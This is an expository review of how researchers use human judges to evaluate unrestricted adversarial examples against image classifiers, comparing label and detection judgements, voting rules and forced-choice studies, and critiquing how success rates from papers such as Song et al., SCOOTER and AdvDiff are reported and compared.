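# Human evaluation of unrestricted adversarial examples and the comparability of their reported success rates

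## Why adversarial examples without a norm bound need human judges

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In the best-known kind of attack, the attacker starts with an ordinary photograph, the source image, and changes its pixels so slightly that it looks the same. The model under attack, the victim model, now mislabels it. An unrestricted adversarial example is also an input that the model gets wrong and people get right, but it may differ from its source by any amount or have no source at all.

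Without a norm bound, it is much harder to tell whether an attack has worked. A computer can do all the checking when the changes are slight, but when they can be large, a person has to look at the pictures, and researchers disagree about what to ask that person.

### What the norm bound does

A norm bound is a cap on the distance between an altered image and its source. Most often it caps the change to each pixel. Brightness values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255, and Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis, gives 8 as a common cap. A pixel with the value 120 can then end up anywhere between 112 and 128. One of the oldest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, spends the whole allowance in one step:

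$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the source image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\varepsilon$ the cap, and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss, then changes the value by the full 8 in the direction that raises the loss, so a value of 120 becomes either 128 or 112.

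Suppose a dataset labels the source image as a lizard. Researchers assume that the altered image still shows a lizard. If the model now classifies it as a whistle, they count a success, and the share of successes is the attack success rate. They can compute this rate for thousands of images without human judges. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the assumption about labels as label propagation, in which an image close enough to a labelled image is given the same label. Researchers still make this assumption, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives the usual reason, that changes this small are mostly invisible to people and carry no meaning.

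A small norm bound is less reliable at keeping changes mostly invisible than at preserving an image's meaning. Jabary cites an experiment in which people picked out images with small bounded changes with 85.4% accuracy. Conversely, Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it counts as a large change under any of the usual norms. A norm bound was therefore not a good test of whether people notice an alteration, but it let researchers keep the original image's label without having anyone check it.

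### What goes missing without it

Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence of the time on MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of handwritten digits. The defence had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They left the digit and a thin margin around it alone but altered the background without limit, and the defence failed on every image. A person can still read the digits, but the altered images are so far from their sources that a bound wide enough to allow them would also allow pictures of other digits. Distance from the source therefore can't be used to tell whether the label still holds.

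*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. A submission need not lie near a labelled image, so human judges have to decide the true class of every one. This takes money and time, and it makes the success rate depend on what the organisers ask the judges.

### Two definitions of success

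Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put human judgement straight into the definition. Let $f$ be the model and let $o$ be an "oracle" that returns the label people would give. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, which are the only images for which $o$ has an answer. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any member of

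$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The definition does not involve a source image or a distance. The norm-bounded version in the same paper also requires a labelled image $x'$ with $\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon$, which the model classifies correctly and people label the same as $x$. Every norm-bounded example therefore also belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. The paper's example is a stop sign. An attacker could manufacture a new sign with a different font and a smaller size, and the attack succeeds if people still read it as a stop sign and the model doesn't.

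Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for running human studies of such images, want more than this. The revised text of the paper sets three conditions:

- people still give the altered image the label of its source;
- the model gives it a wrong label;
- people do not notice the alteration, within a stated tolerance.

Participants rate single images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the mean rating for altered images must be within 0.2 points of the mean for untouched ones.

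These are quite different standards. One attack in the *SCOOTER* study fooled the model by turning a photograph of a green lizard a prominent and unrealistic red. People can presumably still name the animal, but they can also see that the picture has been altered.

Song and colleagues might not accept the red lizard either, since they admit only images that look realistic and do not say how realistic. Their definition therefore raises a mild version of the same concern. Still, an image can look realistic without looking untouched, or untouched without looking realistic, and their stop sign is supposed to look different from the one it replaces.

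A second difference is that the condition $o(x) \neq f(x)$ applies to one image at a time, while the tolerance of 0.2 in the condition on noticing applies to a whole batch, because it compares two averages. One can therefore count the images that satisfy Song and colleagues' definition, but no single image can satisfy or violate the condition on noticing.

The organisers of the two best-known contests took the looser view. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe an attacker who makes "large and visible modifications", and had judges assess whether the content had survived and how good the image looked. Brown and colleagues accept photorealistic computer renderings, and their instructions to judges include nothing about alteration.

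Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) note in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* that even an unrestricted adversarial example, which has no limit on its distance from the original image, must keep the original's meaning, since otherwise the attack has no point. Researchers agree on this requirement and disagree only about whether the change must also go unnoticed by people.

A label judgement is a person's view of what an input shows or means, and a detection judgement is their view of whether someone has altered or synthesised it. Song and colleagues' definition needs label judgements and some check that the image looks realistic. The *SCOOTER* conditions need both label and detection judgements.

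### Which attackers need to go unnoticed

Whether detection should count depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Gilmer and colleagues sorted real and plausible attacks by what the attacker is free to submit. The attacker types and cases below are theirs, and the last column adds the question a human judge would have to answer in each case.

| What the attacker may submit | Case | What people would have to judge |
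|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found | Does it differ at all from the original? |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match | Is it still the same match? |
| Any input that looks real to a person | Banned visitor in disguise, with guards nearby | Does anything look suspicious? |
| Any input with the required content | Email spam | Does the advertisement get across? |
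| Any input whatever | Stolen phone with face unlock | Nothing |

The boxing stream is the clearest case against requiring that changes go unnoticed. The pirate has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with odd cropping or a film of somebody's television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. The requirement also doesn't fit the stolen phone example, which has no onlooker.

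In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need changes that nobody can detect, and found no compelling example. They concede that many attackers would benefit from subtlety, for example by gaining deniability or more time before they are caught. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change will usually make an obvious one. The argument rests on a failed search, and they say a realistic case might still emerge. Even so, the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who wants to require that changes be undetectable.

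Detection judgements are still useful when an attacker has to get past a human onlooker, such as the guards in the table. The guards have never seen the attacker's undisguised face, so they can only judge whether the person in front of them looks normal. Participants in the *SCOOTER* study do something close to this, rating images one at a time without seeing the source alongside. The condition on noticing therefore fits this kind of attacker, but has little to do with the boxing stream.

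Gilmer and colleagues observe that whether people notice a difference depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for one. Participants in the *SCOOTER* study read an explanation of common ways to modify images and then answer the question "Is this image real or modified?" about a hundred times, so they probably notice more modifications than people who haven't been warned would.

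Some adversarial changes don't need to go unnoticed. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) alters the images in exercises to protect them against cheating with AI. On a standard index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the protected images averaged 0.58. Participants saw the clean and protected versions together and judged whether both contained the same answerable content, with "unsure" as an option. Of the definite answers, 97.8% were "same". This question suits exercises because students must be able to solve them but don't need to believe the images are unaltered.

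### Edited images and synthesised images

The choice of question also depends on how the attacker made the image. Editing attacks start from a source image. Some change its colours, for instance by shifting every hue, or by recolouring a wall that could plausibly be any colour while leaving skin and sky unchanged. Others change the texture of objects. More recent ones use a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacker converts the source image into the generator's compressed internal representation (its latent), alters the latent, and converts it back into an image.

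Synthesis attacks have no source image. Song and colleagues trained a generator to draw digits and faces of a requested class, then searched its latent space for images that the victim model misclassified. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) addresses a related task, with a written description instead of a reference image.

Judges can be asked what an edited image shows, whether it shows the same thing as its source, and whether someone has altered it. The last two questions don't apply to a synthesised image, because it has no source to match and nobody has altered it. Judges can still be asked what it shows and whether it is a real photograph or a synthetic one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore study only manipulated images.

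The label judgement also matters more for synthesised images than for edited ones. An editing attack starts with an image whose label someone has already checked, and the label stays correct unless the edit changes the image enough to make it wrong. A generator may produce an image that doesn't show the requested class at all. If the attacker requests a 4 and everyone sees a 9, a model that answers "9" is right, but a researcher who relied on the requested label would wrongly count the image as a successful attack.

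Some attacks fall between editing an existing image and generating a new one. Zhang and colleagues start from several pictures of one particular dog and generate a new picture of it in a different pose and place. The new picture has no single source image, so the natural question is whether it shows the same dog. One of the diffusion attacks in the *SCOOTER* study does start from a source image, but it produced pictures that Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new, with only a vague resemblance to the input.

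Judging the label also needs care when an attacker can add objects to the scene. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, insert a visible second object into the background and steer the victim model towards a chosen wrong label. Three people per image picked the main subject from four labels, and the majority chose the intended subject in 5,398 of 5,400 images. But in a third of the test conditions, the inserted object belonged to the class with the chosen wrong label. If the model labels a picture of a dog with a hummingbird behind it "hummingbird", it has named something that is in the picture. This is an error if the correct label is the main subject, but the image wouldn't count under Brown and colleagues' rules, which require all the judges to be sure that the other class appears nowhere in it.

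### Judging one image or choosing between several

Researchers can collect either kind of judgement in two ways. In a free judgement, a person considers one item alone and answers by their own standard, often with an option such as "unsure" or "none of these". In a forced choice, the person must pick one of two or more items, such as the altered one in a pair. Song and colleagues used a forced choice to test detection. They paired each synthesised image with a real one from the dataset and asked people which was synthetic.

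Scores from the two methods mean different things. Someone who guesses blindly between two images will be right half the time, so an attack that people cannot detect at all scores 50%. A free judgement has no such baseline, because a participant who calls every image real will pass every adversarial image, and a suspicious one may reject many genuine photographs.

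## Asking people what the image shows

Song and colleagues paid people to label their synthesised images, and the headline figures are easy to misread.

### Five votes per image

Song and colleagues make an image of a requested digit by searching the generator's latent space in small steps from a random starting point. If they find no image that fools the model, they keep restarting from new points until they find one.

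Song and colleagues sent the resulting images to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a page of ten images, with a button for every class and one marked "N/A" for images that weren't legitimate or didn't belong to any class. Five workers labelled each image, and the majority vote became its label. Five votes can split two, two and one, but they give no rule for such ties in the paper. As a check, they had workers label ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset. Careless clicking can therefore explain only a small part of any disagreement over the synthesised digits.

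The main test involved two certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a stated share of images, no change within a norm bound can make the model misclassify them. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit to attack each defence. Workers chose the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made to attack the Raghunathan defence and 88.8% of those for the Kolter–Wong defence.

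Both figures were far below average when the requested digit was a 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. The next worst digit was 7, at 80.8% and 81.4%. Without the 1s, the averages would be 90.8% and 92.3%.

The paper calls these figures success rates and prints them next to the certified limits for attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1, which can succeed on no more than 35.0% of images against the Raghunathan defence and 5.8% against the Kolter–Wong defence. The two kinds of number measure different things. The certified limit is a share of a fixed set of images, most of which a bounded attack can't make the model misclassify, whereas all of Song and colleagues' images had fooled the model before any worker saw them. They write that 88.8% of their samples can fool the Kolter–Wong defence, but all of them did, and 88.8% is the share that people assigned to the intended class. An attack that needed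 a thousand restarts per image would therefore get the same success rate as one that needed none, if people assigned the same share of its images to the intended class.

### How selection concentrates the generator's mistakes

Images that fooled the model can also show the wrong class far more often than the generator's images do overall, so showing people only those images overstates the generator's error rate. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class 2% of the time, and an attacker generates 10,000 images and keeps those where the model disagrees with the requested label. Of the 200 images that show the wrong class, the model disagrees with the requested label on, say, 95%, or 190. Of the 9,800 that show the right class, the model gets 1% wrong, or 98. The attacker now has 288 apparent successes, of which 190 (66%) are invalid because they show the wrong class.

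In general, let $w$ be the share of generated images that show the wrong class, $d$ the share of those on which the model disagrees with the requested label, and $e$ the model's error rate on the rest. Then

$$\text{invalid share} = \frac{wd}{wd + (1-w)e}$$

A real attack searches for errors, which raises $e$. If the search makes the model fail on half of the valid images, the invalid share in the example falls from 66% to under 4%. However, the search can also raise $w$, because the model may stop classifying an image as a 3 when the image no longer shows one. The best models also have the smallest $e$, and every apparent success against a perfect classifier would be an image of the wrong class. Label checks therefore matter most against strong defences, where a high success rate is also most impressive.

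Song and colleagues argue in an appendix that most of their successes should be legitimate anyway. They start from a random matrix with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than $K$. If each input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change per output is at most

$$4\varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log 2+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\varepsilon K m$$

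This ceiling rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. It is therefore low for a generator, which turns a short list of latent numbers into many pixels, and high for a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores. If a small step in latent space makes the classifier's prediction differ from the requested label, the error is more likely to come from the classifier than from the generator.

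In terms of the formula above, they are arguing that $wd$ is smaller than $(1-w)e$. Since $w$ is small and $d$ is close to 1, this roughly means that the generator draws the wrong class less often than the classifier makes a mistake. That may well be true, but the appendix doesn't establish it. It compares upper limits on how much the two networks' outputs can change, which don't show how much either output actually changes. It also treats the networks' responses as independent random numbers, which Song and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption, and they say they have no rigorous proof for non-linear models. A small average change per pixel can also still change the class if it affects the right pixels.

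Their own results are a better test of the argument. The bound does not depend on which digit the attacker requests, so the argument should work as well for a 1 as for an 8. However, workers accepted 96.8% of the 8s made against the Raghunathan defence but fewer than half of the 1s. The conclusion therefore holds for most digits, but human evaluation was needed to show this.

The attack's loss function has a term that rewards images which a second classifier, trained together with the generator, still assigns to the requested class. Song and colleagues gave this term a weight of zero in all their MNIST attacks, which makes the result for the 1s less surprising. Only the generator's own training and a penalty for moving far from the random starting point kept a digit in its class.

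### Attacks that took the label for granted

Later synthesis attacks have not always included a check like this. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) retrain the generator so that its images fool the victim model. A second loss term keeps each image close to the one the original generator would have produced. They remark that Song and colleagues' method "needs human evaluation" because nothing in it guarantees a realistic image, but they describe no labelling study of their own. When computing success rates, they appear to treat the requested label as each image's true label. The closest they come to human judgement is marking the unrealistic images in a set of samples with red borders, including some of their own.

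Wang and colleagues also reran Song and colleagues' attack without human checks. On one MNIST model hardened by training on adversarial examples, it fooled the model 84.6% of the time, against 91.4% for AT-GAN. The 86.6% in the original paper is how often people accepted images that had already fooled a model, so its closeness to 84.6% is a coincidence.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) pay more attention to the problem in *AdvDiff*. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, and nudges the picture at each step towards a wrong label chosen in advance. This could easily produce a picture of the wrong class. They call such pictures "flipped-label" examples and warn that the attack success rate can't reveal them. Their own success rate still counts only the victim model's top answer, but in a study described in an appendix, they asked 20 participants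 to pick out flipped labels among MNIST digits. Each participant judged five images per class from each method, which gave 1,000 judgements per method.

Participants flagged 425 of the 1,000 images for Song and colleagues' method and 102 for AdvDiff. The two methods' success rates on LeNet5, a small undefended classifier, were much closer, at 88.5% and 94.2%.

The 42.5% is also about three times the share of images that failed the check in Song and colleagues' own study. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Dai and colleagues told participants to look for flipped labels, which probably made them more suspicious, and they counted single judgements where Song and colleagues counted majority votes. They also used only 50 images per method, made against different victim models. The published figures don't show which of these differences matters most.

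For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Dai and colleagues report a success rate of 99.8% against a standard classifier but no human check of the labels. They rely on computed measures of image quality instead. Even if AdvDiff flips about a tenth of labels on MNIST, the share on ImageNet could be higher or lower.

### Small changes that alter the label

Label judgements are still needed under a norm bound, at least when the bound is large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack and tried to change what people see while keeping the model's answer the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

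Their automated attack takes an MNIST digit, finds the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moves the original towards it as far as the bound allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Then 40 people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original.

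| Change to the digit | Images whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |
| A few pixels by any amount, automated | 55% |

The same people labelled the untouched digits in the same session, so these serve as a control. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The changed labels therefore come from the alterations and not from careless judging.

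The defence in Gilmer and colleagues' background experiment was trained to withstand attacks capped at 0.3. Ordinary attacks don't try to change the label, so they presumably change it in far fewer than 21% of cases. But the assumption that an image keeps its label within this cap is false for some images, and a label check would find them.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified defence, which is proven to keep giving the original label for 87% of test images under any change within a bound of 0.4. On their 100 automated examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the examples made by hand, the match rate was 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people no longer accept that label.

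In this case the missing label check makes the defence look more effective than it is, whereas with a generator it does the same for the attack. In both cases the researcher compares the model's answer with a label that nobody has confirmed for that image.

### How many judges have to agree

Song and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, and Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement. In Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest, at least three judges had to agree unanimously, and an image was void if any judge had doubts.

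Judges first say whether the photo contains a bird, or any depiction of one, anywhere in it. To choose the strongest answer, "definitely yes", a judge must also be "confident that no other tasker will guess" the opposite, so judges have to predict each other's answers. They then answer the same question about a bicycle. The image counts only if every judge says "definitely yes" to one and "definitely no" to the other. The bird or bicycle must also fill at least half of the image, with nothing cut off or hidden, and it can't be a toy or a drawing.

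The choice of rule has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose that each judge accepts a given image with the same probability, independently of the others. The chances that the image passes are then:

| Chance that one judge accepts | Majority of five | All three of three | All five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 94% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 30% | 16% | 3% | 0.2% |

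An image that four people in five would accept nearly always passes a majority vote, but fails two times in three if five judges must all agree. Adding judges makes a majority vote more reliable but unanimity harder to reach, even for fairly clear images, so a unanimous verdict from five people is a stricter standard than one from three.

Song and colleagues' chart of the votes shows that all five workers chose the same label for only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. If they had required unanimity, their success rates of 84% and above would have dropped to about 55% at most, and perhaps lower, since some of the unanimous votes may have been for the wrong class.

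The chart also suggests that some images were much clearer than others. If every image had the same chance of acceptance, each worker would have to accept an image with a probability of about 0.74 to produce a majority rate of about 88%. All five workers would then agree on only 22% of images, which is at most about half the share in the chart. It seems more likely that many images were obvious to everyone, while a sizeable minority were doubtful and many of those were accepted with three or four votes.

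Brown and colleagues had a good reason to be strict. A single confident mistake breaks a defence in their contest, so one wrongly accepted image could lose a team the prize. A wrongly rejected image does the attacker little harm, because each participant can submit up to ten images a day and can upload a similar one. The appeals process also favours defenders. They can take an accepted image they find ambiguous to a review board, which may ask more people or decide for itself, while attackers can appeal only in exceptional cases.

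Requiring unanimity makes less sense for estimating how often an attack works, because it throws out many images that most people would label correctly. A majority vote seems more sensible for that purpose, ideally published with the full distribution of votes, as Song and colleagues did.

The main phase of the contest seems never to have taken place. It was supposed to open once someone had beaten a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues' project page lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scores 100% on all three. In a note there, the organisers say they are verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the note dates from April 2020 and the code last changed on 17 September 2020. A December 2025 listing of the code still gives that date for the last change. The organisers used the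 unanimity rule to choose the photographs for their dataset, but there is no sign that anyone used it to judge an unrestricted attack.

### From ten labels to a thousand

Workers labeling digits can be shown all ten options. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because they expected workers to find them less ambiguous than other datasets. ImageNet is much harder, and *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to ask untrained people to choose among all 1,000 classes. Researchers can instead ask whether a single proposed label is correct, let people type what they see, or offer a short list of labels.

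The yes-or-no question is the cheapest, and ImageNet's makers used it to label their dataset. They searched the internet for pictures of a class and then asked people whether that class was present. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows that a label can sound plausible until you see the alternatives. For example, a feather boa was labelled a "quill", and a school bus a "passenger car". With adversarial images, this bias towards accepting the suggested label helps the attacker. If people see a smudged animal and the question is "Is this a dog?", many will probably say yes, even if they would have called it a wolf given the choice.

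Open naming avoids suggesting an answer. But most people will type "dog" or "lizard", while ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds and species, so someone has to decide which answers match which classes. This format can show that the picture is still of a dog, but only people who know dog breeds can confirm that it is still the right breed.

A short list of labels is a compromise, and Jiang and colleagues used one with four labels in their study of inserted objects. Beyer and colleagues built longer lists to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. They started with the predictions of 19 classifiers and kept those of six, which still covered 97.1% of the labels that experts had given to a sample of 256 images. This left an average of 7.4 candidate labels per image. If all the models agreed with the original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it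 without asking anyone. For the other 24,889 images, five people saw up to eight candidates at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to each if they were at least 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise.

A simple majority vote found only 71.8% of the labels that the experts had accepted, so Beyer and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates how often each person makes mistakes and weights their answers accordingly. This still wasn't enough for images of animals, because ordinary people often can't tell similar species apart, so they counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote for those images. An attack that turns one breed of dog into another poses the same difficulty, because five ordinary judges may be unable to say whether the breed has changed, and a synthesised image has no original label to use as an extra vote.

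The list of answers also limits what people can report. In an attack study, it should include the victim model's answer so that people can report when the model was right. It also needs a "none of these" option. Beyer and colleagues discarded 3,163 images because no label remained, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which relabels 625 of the classes, finds no correct class for about 5% of images.

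Some images also have several correct labels. Beyer and colleagues found several objects or synonymous classes in about 29% of the images they relabelled, and some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically identical. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) puts their figure at 14.9% of the whole validation set and its own at 33.3%, and attributes the difference to more exhaustive labelling. Labels can also be wrong, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates the label error rate in the validation set at about 20%.

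According to Beyer and colleagues, 87% of the images in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor. If an attack changes a model's answer from "desktop computer" to "monitor", the model has still named something in the picture, as with the hummingbird behind the dog. Even without an attack, a correct answer can count as an error. When recent classifiers disagree with an original ImageNet label and only one of the two is right, it is the classifier more often than not, judging by Beyer and colleagues' new labels.

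A study therefore has to ask people both whether the intended label fits the image and whether the model's answer is wrong. With digits, the first question nearly covers the second, because a picture that is clearly a 3 is not also an 8. But an ImageNet photograph can fit more than one label, so a study that asks only about the intended label will count some correct answers as successful attacks.

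## Asking people to pick the altered image from a pair

Label judgements don't show whether people would notice an attack, so researchers often test this with a forced choice between an altered image and an untouched one. In two of the best-known attack papers that use it, the test comes from research on colouring black-and-white photographs.

### How the test works

*Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) tested a program that predicts a photograph's colours from a greyscale copy. Participants saw the real photograph and the recoloured version for one second each, then had unlimited time to click on the one they believed had fake colours. They completed ten practice pairs with feedback, then 40 test pairs without it. In a tenth of the trials the fake had random colours, and participants caught it 87% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. The paper's program fooled them in 32%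 of trials.

If the program had restored every colour exactly, participants could only have guessed, and their expected score would have been 50%. It would be 50% even if they always clicked on the left, as long as the real photograph was equally likely to be on either side. A general suspicion of images wouldn't change the expected score either, because participants have to pick exactly one image from each pair.

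Some papers report how often people correctly pick the altered image, and others report how often people mistake it for the real one. The two figures add up to 100%, so if a program fools people 32% of the time, they pick correctly 68% of the time.

Scores between 50% and 100% are easier to read with a simple model. Suppose people know the answer for certain in a share $k$ of the pairs and guess in the rest. Their share of correct answers is then

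$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

A score of 68% corresponds to knowing the answer in a fraction $k = 0.36$ of pairs and guessing at random on the rest. People are often partly sure, so $k$ is only a rough guide.

### Fixing the success rate and comparing visibility

Song and colleagues used a forced choice to answer an objection to their synthesised digits. The certified defences' guarantees cover only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, so an attacker could instead raise the cap on a conventional attack until it worked. They tried this with projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method while staying under the cap. They raised the cap until the attack succeeded about as often as their own, then paired adversarial images at random with untouched digits and asked people to pick the adversarial one from each pair.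 The last column below applies the formula above to their results.

| Defence | Attack | Success rate | Correct picks | Share "known" ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan | Conventional, cap 0.31 | 86.0% | 92.9% | 86% |
| Raghunathan | Synthesised | 86.6% | 76.8% | 54% |
| Kolter–Wong | Conventional, cap 0.2 | 83.5% | 87.6% | 75% |
| Kolter–Wong | Synthesised | 88.8% | 78.2% | 56% |

This is a sound design because a lower cap would have made the conventional images look cleaner but fool the defences less often. A comparison at unequal success rates would therefore mostly reflect where the researchers had set the cap. The success rates match only loosely for the Kolter–Wong defence, where the conventional attack succeeds less often. This mismatch is harmless because raising the cap would probably have made the conventional images even easier to spot.

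A more serious worry is that the success rates measure different things. The 86.6% for synthesised images comes from the label check, while the 86.0% for conventional images apparently reflects only the model's mistakes. However, the share of finished images that both fool the model and keep their label is still 86.6% for synthesised images and at most 86.0% for conventional ones, so the synthesised images still at least match the conventional ones if we ignore restarts.

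The test supports the claim that the synthesised digits look more realistic than conventional ones at a similar success rate, but it doesn't show that they look real. A score of 77% is slightly more than halfway from guessing to perfect detection. Song and colleagues expected better generators to widen the gap between the two attacks, which is plausible, but they didn't test ordinary digits from the same generator that don't fool the classifier. Without that control, one can't tell how much of the 77% is due to the attack and how much to the generator. They also don't report how many judgements they collected, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

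### From "which is fake?" to "which is more realistic?"

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Its human study follows the colouring research, except that participants had to choose the "more *visually realistic*" image. Each altered image appeared next to its own source for two seconds. In 2,740 judgements from 93 people, participants chose the altered image 47.0% of the time.

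Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, cite both studies as models for their own. Their first attack, cAdv, uses a colouring program, given some of the original colours as hints, to recolour a photograph so that the classifier mislabels it. The second, tAdv, adds texture from another image, usually one from the class the attacker wants the classifier to output. Workers saw each pair for three seconds and then had five minutes to identify "the realistic one". At least ten workers judged each of the 600 pairs per attack, and 598 workers took part overall. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for cAdv and 43.3% for tAdv, and Bhattad and colleagues conclude that workers struggle to tell the images apart.

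Those two figures come from the best-scoring of four settings for each attack. Across all four, scores ranged from 42.7% to 47.6% for cAdv and from 40.6% to 43.3% for tAdv. The best-scoring cAdv setting was also the easiest to defend against. After JPEG compression, which removes some adversarial changes, 38.2% of its images still fooled the model, compared with 52.3% for the lowest-scoring setting. A preference score quoted next to a success rate should therefore come from the same setting.

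Song and colleagues had compared attacks with similar success rates, and Bhattad and colleagues tried comparing attacks that changed the image by similar amounts. They took a conventional iterative attack, whose images people chose 49.7% of the time, and relaxed its cap on the size of the change to bring it closer to their own attacks. People then chose its images 33.2% of the time. The three versions of cAdv in this comparison changed individual pixels by even more, yet people chose their images between 43.7% and 47.6% of the time. People could evidently spot coarse noise under these conditions, so the test can detect some alterations. Smooth changes of colour bothered them much less.

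*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face recognition systems. It edits one attribute of a face, such as hair colour or glasses, and blends the original with the edited version until the system mistakes the person for a chosen target. Participants saw the original and altered faces for two seconds, then had unlimited time to pick the more "reasonably-looking" one. The 77 participants gave 2,620 judgements in total. They chose the altered face 39.1% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a pixel-based attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW).

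Both attacks had to meet the same strict threshold for how closely the altered face matched the target, so this comparison resembles Song and colleagues' design. The edited faces also fooled a commercial face-verification service more often, 67.7% of the time against 37.2% for CW. In a second study with a looser threshold, the score for edited faces rose to 45.4%, which Qiu and colleagues call very close to random guessing. But faces made with that threshold fooled the same service only 20.0% of the time.

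Fazlija and colleagues object that none of the human studies by Song, Bhattad, Qiu and others offers statistically significant insights. That seems too harsh if the question is only whether people beat chance. If the 2,740 judgements were independent, a score of 47.0% would be about three standard errors below 50%, which suggests people did slightly better than guessing even against the pixel-moving attack. But the judgements weren't independent, because each person gave about 29 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

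The published margins of error don't help much. The pixel-moving study and Qiu and colleagues both report "± 1.96%" for every score, whether it is 30% or 47%. A 95% margin depends on the score and the number of judgements, and 1.96 is the multiplier used to calculate it, so the multiplier seems to have been printed in place of the result. If Qiu and colleagues' judgements were split evenly between their two attacks, the margin on each score would be about 2.5 points, again assuming independent judgements. The gap of nearly nine points between the two attacks is probably still too large to be due to chance.

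Fazlija and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise the lack of checks on participants. They expect colour-blind people to overrate attacks that alter colour, and Bhattad and colleagues describe no screening for colour blindness.

### What the other image shows

The untouched image in a pair can be either the altered image's source or an unrelated picture. Bhattad and colleagues don't say explicitly which they used, but they seem to have used unrelated pictures. Pairing each of their 200 altered images per attack with its source would give only 200 pairs, and they report 600 pairs.

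Their results varied widely by class. With the conventional attack at its ordinary, barely visible strength, people chose the altered image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. For cAdv, the figures were 65% and 30%. Bhattad and colleagues note that users are biased towards some classes. That bias couldn't have affected the choice if both images in a pair had shown the same object. In many of these trials, people were apparently choosing a duck over a photocopier, regardless of which image had been altered.

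This matters because such choices pull the average towards 50%. An altered photocopier loses to a clean duck in one pair, and a clean photocopier loses to an altered duck in another. Suppose the subject decides three pairs in four, and people prefer the altered image only 40% of the time in the rest. The overall score is then

$$0.75 \times 50\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 47.5\%$$

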